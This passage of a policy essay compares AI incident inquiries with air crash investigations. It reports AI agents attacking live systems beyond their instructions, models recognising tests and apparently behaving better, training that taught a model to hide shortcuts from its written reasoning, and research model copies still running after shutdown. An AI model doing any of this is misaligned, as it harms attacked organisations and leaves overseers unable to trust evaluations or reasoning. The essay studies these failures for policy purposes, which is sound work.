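| 1% | 0.5% | 4,673 |

The feature doubles the rate in every row, but the number of runs grows about eightyfold. If each run lasted ten hours, like the shortest of the runs in which Anthropic's models broke into live systems, the middle row would take 8,700 hours of agent time. Investigators could do the runs in parallel, but somebody would have to pay for them. Investigators would also have to limit how many features they tested, because they should expect about one false alarm for every twenty irrelevant features.

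AISI's main comparison did not need many runs, because a drop from 25 attacks in 25 runs to 3 in 25 is far too big to be chance. But 3 in 25 is a rough measurement, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%. A government would need more runs to find out whether an explicit warning works 90% of the time or only 70%.

AISI also saved a great deal of effort by restarting the model just before the attack. The full attack happened in one of the 43 original Mythos 5 runs. At that rate, investigators starting from the beginning would need 128 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Restarting just before the attack shows whether a model will continue an attack it has already prepared, but reveals little about why it began preparing one.

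### A model that suspects a test

To study how attacks begin, AISI also ran eight models through 100 new hacking scenarios, each with a target the model was allowed to attack. An AI model simulated the environment, including the internet. Each scenario began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
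|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
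| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros probably mean different things. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it predicted the attack would fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead. Opus 5.5's zero in 300 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. That limit could be higher, because the runs repeated 100 scenarios three times and were not fully independent.

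Mythos 5.1 looks like a great improvement on Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues are not sure it is. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its behaviour, while newer Claude models did so much more often. A model that recognises such a test may behave well for that reason alone, and the investigators would then underestimate how often it attacks.

A test can overstate how readily a model attacks if the model suspects that the internet it is using is fake, because it may then attack expecting no real person to suffer. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so AISI left it out of its main analysis of the July incident. Its attacks still went outside its instructions, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real maintainer.

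De Havilland had a similar problem with the Comet when an earlier test strengthened the cabin section and made a later result too good. Once engineers understood this, they could test a fresh section instead. AI investigators can't stop a capable model from recognising a test, and a rerun after an emergency will often be easy to recognise because its websites and servers are imitations.

Training can also produce this kind of difference directly. In an experiment described in IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models learned to behave safely in what looked like tests and unsafely elsewhere, based on superficial signs such as writing style. IBM compares this with the diesel cars that Volkswagen programmed to run cleaner during inspections, although an AI model could learn such behavior without anyone at the developer intending it.

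Investigators can make a model less likely to suspect a test by imitating real use more closely. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants. They used scenarios that the models could not reliably tell from real use, and confirmed no cases of sabotage. Investigators can also search the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion and report results separately for runs that show none, though a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

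This is the weakness in AI investigation most likely to get worse. Suspicion that the surroundings were fabricated rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra. If later models recognise nearly every rerun, investigators will lose much of their current advantage over people studying a crash and will have to rely more on the original transcripts and training records.

### Google's misplaced penalty

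Google had the training records that AISI lacked. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a mistake in one of the company's training runs. Google was penalising a model for taking shortcuts, which meant satisfying the letter of a task without doing the work. Google accidentally applied the penalty to what the model wrote in its reasoning as well.

Under the penalty, shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Part of the apparent improvement came from the model learning to leave shortcuts out of its written reasoning. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

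Reruns alone could hardly have uncovered this cause. An outside team might have noticed that the reasoning omitted many shortcuts, but the omission could have had many causes. Google could connect it to a known error at a known point in training. A second training run with the penalty applied only to the model's actions would test the suspected cause directly, as the tank test did for the Comet.

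The case should also make investigators more careful with transcripts. A developer that had made the same mistake without noticing could hand over complete, genuine records, and investigators might still underestimate how often its model cheated. They would need to know how the company had trained the model before deciding how much weight to give the model's written reasoning. Access to training records is therefore important even when investigators only want to establish what happened.

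### Model behaviour and management decisions

Nguyen and colleagues warned that an inquiry into model behaviour can end up defending the company. They argue that a model's output results from decisions people made and does not show an intention of its own. They use the term "AI model hazards" instead of "misalignment", meaning conventional failures of safeguards for which a company can be held responsible. They see no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled its agents.

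Their strongest evidence concerns what OpenAI did after it confirmed on 20 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It did not shut down the research models until 23 July. It stopped training and running them on 25 July, and on 29 July it found one last copy still active. Reruns would not reveal any of this. Investigators would need internal messages, approval records and interviews, including with the three researchers whom OpenAI fired. Nguyen and colleagues say the three had raised alarms about OpenAI's internal processes before they were fired.

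Air crash inquiries routinely cover both the machine and the management. In October 2018, software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, and 189 people died. The Indonesian investigators explained how the software had behaved and listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, a repair that had left the sensor miscalibrated, and gaps in the airline's maintenance log. Their description of the software showed which of Boeing's decisions to examine, so it did not excuse the company.

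AISI's experiments suggest that the model matters too. In the same 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 5 in 1%. The surroundings and the management of the test were the same for both models, so they cannot explain the gap. Anthropic's choices about how to train the two models probably help explain it, and differences in test awareness may too. Investigators who ask why a model behaves badly will therefore often end up examining corporate decisions, if the terms of their inquiry allow it.

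The danger Nguyen and colleagues describe is greatest when an inquiry has to stop at the model, as the one at OpenAI did. Even the framework by Ezell and colleagues could encourage investigators to stop there. It counts a developer's design choices as system factors but, unlike the aviation scheme it cites, has no separate levels for supervision and the organisation. Adding them would be easy. Sidhu and colleagues already recommend that companies preserve records of safeguards, oversight and approvals alongside the technical logs. Companies may resist because these records would be more useful than rerun results to someone suing them.

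### Does a recommendation need a full explanation?

People may need protection before anyone can fully explain a failure. BEA recommended longer-lasting beacons before it knew why Flight 447 had crashed. After its July incident, AISI stopped allowing internet access as standard in its cyber tests. This protects outsiders whether Mythos 5 acted from motivated reasoning, poor training or a badly written summary. Engineers can test such a barrier by trying to get through it.

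The Comet shows the danger of acting without an explanation. Its engineers fixed many plausible faults and let passengers back on board, with no way of testing whether they had fixed the right one. Grounding the fleet had protected passengers against every possible cause while it lasted, but the modifications could protect them only if the engineers had thought of the actual cause.

Retraining a model is more like modifying the Comet than grounding it. If a developer retrains a model after an emergency and the rate of attacks in reruns falls from 60% to almost nothing, the model may have become safer, or it may have become better at spotting reruns. Google's 61% fall is a real example of a measurement that improved partly for the wrong reason. Investigators can endorse such a fix without knowing everything about the cause, but they need to understand it well enough to know that the test measures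 the right thing.

Within days, a joint investigation could advise developers to close a connection, withdraw a model or restrict what an agent may do, while explaining that the cause was still unknown. It should take longer to assess any claim that retraining has fixed the model. Before accepting such a claim, the other states should ask for reruns in situations the developer had not seen, a count of how often the model showed signs of detecting a test, and a description of what had changed in training, which only the developer can supply.

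## States and airlines share an interest in safety, AI rivals do so only in part

A developer may hold the only record of how it trained a model that went wrong, and showing that record to foreign investigators could harm it more than the emergency did. Aircraft manufacturers rarely face this problem. Boeing sends engineers to crashes even in countries that would readily blame the company, and it usually gains more from a correct explanation than from silence.

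### Why rivals open their books after a crash

Airlines often fly the same type of aircraft as one that has crashed abroad. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia in March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the type within days. Airlines that had never had an accident with it lost the use of their MAXs for more than a year, so they needed to know the cause almost as much as Ethiopian Airlines did.

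Passengers don't distinguish very carefully between airlines. A crash makes some of them nervous about flying in general, so an airline is unlikely to win many customers from a competitor's crash. Airlines seldom advertise that they are safer than their competitors, presumably because the subject puts people off.

Governments have a long-term reason to cooperate. If Guyana shut Jamaica's experts out of an inquiry, it could expect the same treatment when a Guyanese aircraft crashed in Jamaica. Any country with an airline could be the next to need access to a foreign inquiry.

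Cooperating on a crash investigation also gives away little of commercial or military value. The inquiry into Air France Flight 447 explained why the stall warning had stopped at very low speeds. The finding embarrassed Airbus, but Boeing couldn't have used it to build a better airliner, and an air force would have found little of interest in it.

Sharing safety findings can help a country's commercial rivals. Britain published its findings on the Comet, so American manufacturers could learn from de Havilland's lost aircraft. Boeing's 707 entered service in the same month as the redesigned Comet 4 and outsold it many times over. Boeing had other advantages, including a bigger aircraft, and publication probably made little difference to sales. Still, a government that cared only about its own manufacturer might have kept the results of its water-tank tests secret.

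AI developers learn far less from one another's failures than airlines do. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) contrasts the NTSB's detailed public record with AI incident databases, which depend mainly on news reports. A developer can learn from these databases that a competitor's chatbot gave dangerous advice, but seldom why it did so.

### Where cooperation breaks down in aviation

Prosecutors do not always share the investigators' priorities. On 29 September 2006 a Brazilian airliner collided with a business jet over the Amazon. All 154 people on the airliner died, while the jet landed safely. Brazil held the passports of the jet's two American pilots for about two months, and a Brazilian court convicted both in 2011, after they had gone home. The prosecution may have been justified, but it could make pilots elsewhere less willing to talk freely after an accident abroad.

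National interest can also distort the findings, or at least make other states suspect that it has. Ethiopia's final report on the 2019 crash focused on Boeing's software. The NTSB agreed that the software had played a central part, but thought the report neglected the crew's performance. It complained that Ethiopia had left its comments out of the report, and published them itself. Each state had something to protect, since Ethiopia owned the airline and Boeing is an American company. Readers could at least compare the two accounts, because the Americans had seen the evidence.

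Bereaved families may also sue the airline, the manufacturer or both, and a company's lawyers will generally prefer its engineers to say as little as possible. To address this, US law bars any part of an NTSB accident report from evidence in a civil suit for damages. NTSB rules treat its investigators' factual reports as separate documents, which lawyers may use. A family's lawyer can therefore show a jury what the investigators found on the runway, but not the NTSB's opinion about the probable cause.

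These failures are serious, but states usually keep their shared interest in safety, because even a government that is angry about one crash still has aircraft flying in other countries' airspace.

### Explanations that would help a competitor

The explanation of an AI failure can also help someone build a stronger model. Training in persistence and teamwork may have contributed to the Hugging Face breach, and a competitor would want to know about that training because both qualities are valuable in an agent that does legitimate work.

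Some causes are less sensitive. Google published an account of its misplaced penalty, with figures, and a competitor who read it would mostly learn how to avoid a mistake. Companies will probably share their mistakes more readily than the parts of their training that worked too well. But investigators can't tell in advance which they will find, so a developer that has to agree to the scope beforehand will assume they will find the more sensitive kind.

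The effect on customers also differs. A breach at one AI company may frighten customers and bring stricter laws across the industry, which gives competitors some reason to help. But competitors can also gain from a breach, because a hospital that stops trusting one model can switch to another company's within days, and some developers present their safety record as a reason to choose them. Anthropic's conduct in July fits the more hopeful view that competitors will help, because it searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and published what it found. However, it disclosed what its models had done, which is less commercially damaging than revealing how it had made them.

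Governments have their own reasons for secrecy. They expect AI to make their economies richer and their armed forces stronger, and in 2022 the United States began restricting China's access to the most advanced AI chips. Letting a Chinese accredited representative read an American company's training records would give China the kind of help these restrictions were meant to prevent. British MPs invited four AI companies to give evidence in October. The possible questions listed in UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) included what would prevent competition between companies or countries from causing a race to the bottom in safety.

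If AI is already advancing faster than people can make it safe, a report on an AI emergency that helps every developer catch up could increase the risk it was written to reduce. Aviation never had this problem, since nobody thinks that publishing the cause of a crash makes flying more dangerous. This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it also suits companies that have their own reasons to withhold information.

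### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

Anthropic made that argument in the autumn of 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a risk assessment, not an accident inquiry. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which is what competitors would most like to copy.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period between March 2024 and October 2025. On clearly defined tasks, they concluded, its models were probably getting better at roughly double the earlier pace, though a multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

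METR could publish this conclusion but not most of its reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of bottlenecks that might slow the company down. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

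METR had kept the right to say when a redaction mattered. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which would be useful in any inquiry that has to keep secrets. Even so, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal" (noted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Wijk and colleagues had admitted a similar worry after the Hugging Face inquiry, in which OpenAI controlled what they could publish.

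Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full text. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a reply dated 4 December, writing that the redacted material was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

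Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but not for withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He said Anthropic's reasoning strengthened his concern that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne is right that showing a document to a few people is different from publishing it, and White's letter does not explain why such limited disclosure would help a competitor. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks. It could also worry about the precedent, because if a British committee may read the full text, it is hard to justify refusing a French or Indian one.

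Mowshowitz (2026) was more forgiving in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He wanted fewer redactions, but thought them acceptable if there would have been no report without them. He also suggested that the US Congress should obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. That would solve the problem for Americans, but a foreign parliament has much less power over documents held in California, and a foreign investigator without a treaty would have less still.

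An accident inquiry would not need everything that Anthropic removed. Investigators can explain why an agent attacked a hospital without knowing how quickly the developer expects to improve its next model. But they might well need to know how the company had rewarded the agent in training, and OpenAI cut some details of that kind from the Hugging Face report. Developers would probably withhold less after an emergency than the METR case suggests, but the overlap between what they keep secret and what investigators need is large enough to hinder an inquiry.

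### How long two rivals would go on sharing

A simple repeated game illustrates the problem. Suppose two countries each have a leading AI developer, and each suffers one serious incident a year. A country gains *b* from reading the other's findings and loses *c* by disclosing its own, so if both share, each gains *b* − *c* every year. If one country reads the other's findings but keeps its own secret, it gains *b* that year, and sharing then ends for good.

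Whether cheating pays depends on how much a government cares about next year. Let *w* be the value today of a point it will receive next year, so that *w* = 0.5 means next year's points count half as much as this year's. Sharing for ever is worth

(*b* − *c*) + *w*(*b* − *c*) + *w*²(*b* − *c*) + … = (*b* − *c*) / (1 − *w*)

and cheating is worth *b*. Sharing lasts only if the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to *w* ≥ *c*/*b*.

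Suppose, using invented numbers, that each country gains *b* = 20 points a year from the other's disclosures and loses *c* = 5 by making its own, which might resemble an air crash. To cooperate, governments need a *w*, the weight they give next year relative to this one, of at least 0.25. At *w* = 0.5, sharing is worth 15/0.5 = 30 and cheating only 20, so even fairly impatient governments will cooperate. If disclosure means giving away training methods and *c* rises to 40, each country loses 20 points in every year that both share, and neither government would agree to that, however patient it was.

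Suppose the foreign investigators read the sensitive records in a closed room, take no copies, and publish only their conclusions. If this cuts *c* from 40 to 12, sharing becomes possible again, but only if *w* is at least 0.6.

In the game, each country always finds out when the other cheats. This is nearly true of airliner crashes, but a government could easily hide an AI incident that happened during a company's own test. If a country notices only a fraction *q* of the other's cheating, the condition becomes *w* ≥ *c* / (*c* + *q*(*b* − *c*)). The last column of the table uses *q* = 0.5.

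| Cost of disclosing | Yearly gain if both share | Lowest *w* if all cheating comes to light | Lowest *w* if half does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 12 (closed room) | 8 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 40 | −20 | Impossible | Impossible |

Governments routinely plan further ahead than a *w* of 0.6 implies, but *w* also falls if the arrangement may not last. If a government thinks there is a 40% chance each year that one country will pull so far ahead in AI that it no longer needs the other's help, *w* can't exceed 0.6, even if the government is perfectly patient. In the article on METR's findings, Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation put AI that fully improves itself less than a year away. A government that believed this would put very little weight on favours it might receive in 2028.

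Closed rooms can also make sharing less useful. If investigators can't take their notes home to their own engineers, the other country's findings may be worth 15 to them instead of 20, which raises the minimum *w* to 12/15, or 0.8. The two countries may also gain different amounts. A country whose companies are well ahead may learn little from the other's incidents, and if it gains only 10 while losing 12, it will not share at all.

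The game leaves out ways of changing the payoffs. The European Union can already fine developers that withhold required documents, and a government with a large market could bar models whose developers do not cooperate after an emergency. These penalties could make a company disclose even when *c* is larger than *b*. They would work less well on a government that regarded its leading model as a strategic asset.

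### What governments and companies have promised

Governments and companies both say they have a common interest in safety, and they said so often in late 2026. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), also known as the Paris Call, refers to a "shared interest and common responsibility" and states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Six countries supported it on 9 November. They appear to be Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, the countries tagged in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026).

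Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reported that the participants had pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. A warning is useful to another country's hospitals, but it need not include evidence about what caused the incident.

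*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. It set no deadlines and promised outside testing only "where appropriate". Two months before the declaration, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The phrase "where appropriate" would not prevent a signatory from doing the same.

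The United States has preferred to deal with its own companies. On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The auditors might help investigators, because they will have seen a company's controls before anything went wrong. But the steps Reuters described do not include telling another government about an incident.

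Britain has the most ambitious proposal, which is to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree on a Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office said in November that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The government added in a written answer to Parliament, *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), that its AI Security Institute would publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Agreed standards for preserving logs or describing an incident would help a joint investigation even if governments agreed on nothing else.

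In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Britain's AI minister what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face breach, and whether they were adequate. In her letter, published by the House of Commons (2026), she also asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient.

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither the meeting nor the agreement required either country to tell the other about an AI incident.

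| | Who has agreed | What they must disclose about an incident | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Six states and ten companies | Warnings about serious incidents, with no deadline | The United States, China, Google and Meta, among others |
| White House Accord | The US government and AI companies | Nothing to other states in the steps announced by early December | Other governments |
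| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Risks and incidents, in terms still to be negotiated | – |
| US–China statements of 2024 | The two governments | Nothing | Other governments |

The European Union's rules go further than any of these declarations. According to Ezell and colleagues, a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice committed signatories to reporting the model outputs that led to a serious incident and, as far as they could reconstruct it, the chain of events behind it. But these reports go to authorities in the EU, and a Kenyan investigator would have no right to read them.

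The declarations still have some value, because governments that expected no benefit from cooperation would probably not have announced it in November. A warning system is a natural place to begin because states give up little by issuing warnings. In terms of the game, states have agreed to share where *c* is about 5, but none has yet agreed to share where it is 12.

### Whether reporting should bring protection from blame

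Companies also keep quiet because what they disclose may end up in court. The legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis argues that the EU's AI incident rules should follow aviation in separating reports from liability and setting up independent investigation authorities. Ansari, who summarises the argument, adds that investigators should be separate from regulators. Otherwise, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

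*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, points to an EU aviation regulation that combines mandatory reporting with protection from punishment and the removal of identifying details. People in aviation call this approach "just culture". A mechanic who reports fitting the wrong bolt should not be punished for an honest mistake, but the protection does not cover wilful misconduct or extreme carelessness.

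Reports would be much harder to anonymize in AI than in aviation. A report about a badly fitted bolt could concern any of thousands of mechanics, but only a handful of companies could have launched tens of thousands of agents in a hacking test, and one sentence about the event would identify OpenAI. *Beyond Predictable Paths* makes the general point that a rare combination of categories can identify a case by itself. It also notes that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, so a promise not to punish would remove only one reason for staying silent.

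Victims and prosecutors have a strong objection to any rule that hides what a developer knew beforehand. If an agent's cancelled orders leave a hospital without insulin, a patient's family needs that information, and hiding it would protect the company instead of them. Just culture was also designed mainly for employees who report their own mistakes, and it is less clear that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars needs the same protection.

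California's suit against OpenAI shows how much a lawsuit and a safety investigation can overlap. A safety investigator would want to ask the same engineers why nobody acted on the warnings that the state says they missed. With a court case under way, the investigator may never learn, for example, that the alert arrived during a staff meeting or looked just like fifty false alarms.

But the legal cases may reveal facts that no safety inquiry could have obtained. Wijk and colleagues had no power to demand anything, whereas a court can order OpenAI to hand over its internal messages. Aviation can keep its investigators away from the courts because they have strong powers of their own. If lawmakers barred the use of AI companies' reports in lawsuits before creating an investigator with similar powers, they would weaken the only people who can currently force a company to answer.

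The American rule for NTSB reports suggests a workable way to divide the evidence. An AI investigator could keep interviews with engineers, and its own opinions about the cause, out of civil suits. Courts could still use server logs and agents' transcripts, since these record what happened even if nobody is willing to talk. Companies might store fewer transcripts in response, so the law would have to require companies to keep them. In a joint investigation, each state would also have to honour the protection in its own courts. An engineer in San Francisco will gain little from a Kenyan promise of confidentiality if the American representative can pass the interview to a prosecutor in the United States.

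This gap looks possible to close, at least between countries whose courts follow the law. Closing it requires careful drafting and some restraint by prosecutors, but it doesn't require companies to become less competitive or states to trust rivals with their secrets.

### When a state suspects an attack

All of this assumes that nobody wanted the emergency to happen. When investigators suspect that someone did, criminal investigators can quickly take over the inquiry. EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed off Massachusetts on 31 October 1999, killing 217 people. Because the aircraft fell in international waters, Egypt had the right to lead the investigation, which it delegated to the NTSB. Within about two weeks, the Americans suspected that a pilot had crashed the aircraft on purpose and were preparing to hand the case to the FBI. Egypt objected, and the NTSB kept the case.

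The NTSB concluded in 2002 that the relief first officer's control inputs had caused the crash of EgyptAir Flight 990, but it did not determine why he had made them. Egypt's investigators blamed a mechanical fault. Egypt had chosen the NTSB to lead the investigation, and both Egypt and the United States had access to the wreckage and the recorders, but they still could not agree once the question concerned the officer's intentions.

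After an AI emergency, states will probably suspect each other first. An agent may break into a hospital because someone ordered it to, because someone tampered with its training, or because it pursued an innocent task by bad means. The hospital's logs could look the same in each case. When agents attacked Hugging Face, the company could not tell at first who was responsible. If the agents had belonged to a Chinese laboratory, the US government might well have taken the attack for espionage, and the Chinese government would have suspected much the same of agents from California.

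The victim's government would then have a reason to hide its own evidence, because logs from the attacked network might reveal how the country's intelligence services had detected the intruder, or which weaknesses had not been fixed. Officials who plan retaliation would take over the case from those who write safety recommendations.

An innocent state, on the other hand, would have a stronger reason to disclose. In the closed-room example, a state loses 12 by showing its records. If it would lose 15 from sanctions by staying silent, it does better to disclose even if the two countries never cooperate again. But a guilty state would want to look innocent and could fabricate transcripts. Log fingerprints deposited abroad would be little help, because a government running a secret operation would be unlikely to have deposited any.

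Two hostile states are unlikely to establish through a joint investigation whether an AI emergency was intended, and the attempt could destroy whatever cooperation they had. They could still agree in advance on a few questions that each would answer within a day or two, whatever it suspected. Each could say whether the AI agents involved came from a company in its country, whether they are still running, and which other networks they have entered. A government could answer all three questions without opening any training records. It could also lie, but if it claimed that the agents had stopped while they were still moving through a hospital's network, the hospital would soon know.

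## Few manufacturers and standard aircraft

A government can say whether an AI agent came from one of its own companies only if someone knows who built it. An airliner's manufacturer is rarely in doubt, because investigators usually know the aircraft type before they reach the crash site, and the manufacturer is nearly always Airbus or Boeing.

Airbus delivered 793 commercial aircraft in 2025 (Airbus, 2026), and Boeing delivered 600, according to Forecast International's *Airbus and Boeing Report December 2025 Commercial Aircraft Orders and Deliveries* (2026). COMAC, the Chinese manufacturer trying to enter the market, cut its 2025 delivery target for the C919 from 75 aircraft to 25, according to AeroXplorer's *Final Delivery Tally and OEM Tracker*. Even if COMAC met the lower target, Airbus and Boeing accounted for about 98% of the three companies' deliveries.

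The designs are also standard. The National (2026) reported that 440 of the 600 aircraft Boeing delivered were 737 MAXs, so one family made up nearly a third of Airbus and Boeing's combined deliveries. When an aircraft from such a family crashes, investigators can compare it with hundreds of others.

### Type certificates and the State of Design

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, its manufacturer must convince a regulator that the design meets published safety standards. The regulator then issues a type certificate, which defines the approved design and the limits within which crews may fly it. Software has to meet standards too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these, DO-178C, which requires documents that let a regulator trace the software through its whole life cycle. An airline that wants to alter an aircraft,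 for example by fitting an internet antenna to the roof, needs further approval.

The certificate helps investigators identify the kind of failure. If the aircraft didn't match the approved design, they look for a mistake in manufacturing or maintenance. If it did match, and the crew stayed within the limits, they suspect the design.

The State of Design is the state with legal authority over the organisation responsible for the aircraft's design. Its regulator can demand data from the manufacturer, which can't sell the aircraft without the regulator's certificate. The State of Design must appoint an accredited representative if the state leading an inquiry asks it to take part. Guyana, for example, has no power over Boeing, but it can reach Boeing's engineers through the United States.

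The regulator can also apply the lesson to the whole fleet by issuing an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or change every aircraft of the type, sometimes before the next flight. The State of Design must send this information to other states, which decide what their own airlines have to do. If the aircraft are too dangerous to fly before they are repaired, regulators ground the type.

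### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, software called MCAS pushed down the nose of Lion Air's 737 MAX. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Satellite tracking showed that it had climbed and dived in a similar way to the Lion Air plane, and a screw from its tail was in a position that would have forced the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, cited the tracking data and the wreckage when it grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March. China had grounded it on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March.

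The MAX had crashed twice in roughly half a million flights. At a rate of 0.2 fatal crashes per million flights, which is about normal for modern jets, the expected number of crashes would have been 0.1. The chance of two or more would then have been 1 − *e*^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1), or about 1 in 200. Regulators therefore had good reason to suspect the design before anyone had read the Ethiopian flight recorders. They could make this calculation only because a single type had made all the flights.

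In November 2020 the FAA let the MAX return to service once each aircraft had received new software that compared two sensors instead of relying on one. The European regulator approved its return two months later, after its own review and with some extra conditions.

But having so few manufacturers had also helped the fault pass certification. Few people outside Boeing understood the aircraft well, and the FAA relied on Boeing's employees to do much of the certification work. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the tail about four times as far at each activation. The FAA staff who decided what training pilots needed did not know this, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived them. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the model could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It still let the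 aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix.

A State of Design that has approved a dangerous design has its own reputation to protect in a joint investigation. The NTSB's independence from the FAA helped when it represented the United States in the Indonesian and Ethiopian inquiries. In September 2019 the NTSB criticised Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, which the FAA had accepted. A month later, ten aviation authorities, including China's, published a joint review of how the FAA had certified the 737 MAX.

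### The few developers at the frontier

The strongest AI models also come from a small group of companies. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress in August 2026, names eight developers of frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the best available. Six are American, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead. The other two, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are Chinese.

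Most of the American companies' best models are hosted, meaning the developer or a cloud partner runs the model and customers use it over the internet. An inquiry into a hosted model would have much of what an air crash inquiry has, because the developer holds the design data and its home government could pass a law to demand them. A foreign investigator would still need that government's help, which no treaty guarantees.

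Copies of the same weights are also more alike than any two airliners. On the 737 MAX, for instance, the warning that sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. If a hosted model has a flaw for users in Nairobi, everyone else using the same version has it too, including any armed forces among the customers.

### Twelve weeks of Claude Fable 5

The difficulty is that a version may not last long. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) together give this history of one model:

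| Date (2026) | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to selected partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws both on government orders |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers |
| 7 August | Anthropic relaxes the biology safeguards, so the classifiers divert about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model |
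| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |

Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX five years before receiving it. By contrast, a hospital that built an agent on Fable 5 in June could have had a noticeably different agent by August without changing anything itself.

Investigators would also need to know which model had answered. When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it. A fault in the weights could affect both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but a fault in one of Fable 5's extra safeguards would not affect Mythos 5.

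A small update can change an AI model a great deal. When AISI reran the tests, Mythos 5.1 attacked far less often than Mythos 5, though perhaps partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Tech Policy Press points out that a relatively small amount of training late in development can change what a model can do without crossing the computing thresholds that regulators use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions may become misleading "within days or weeks".

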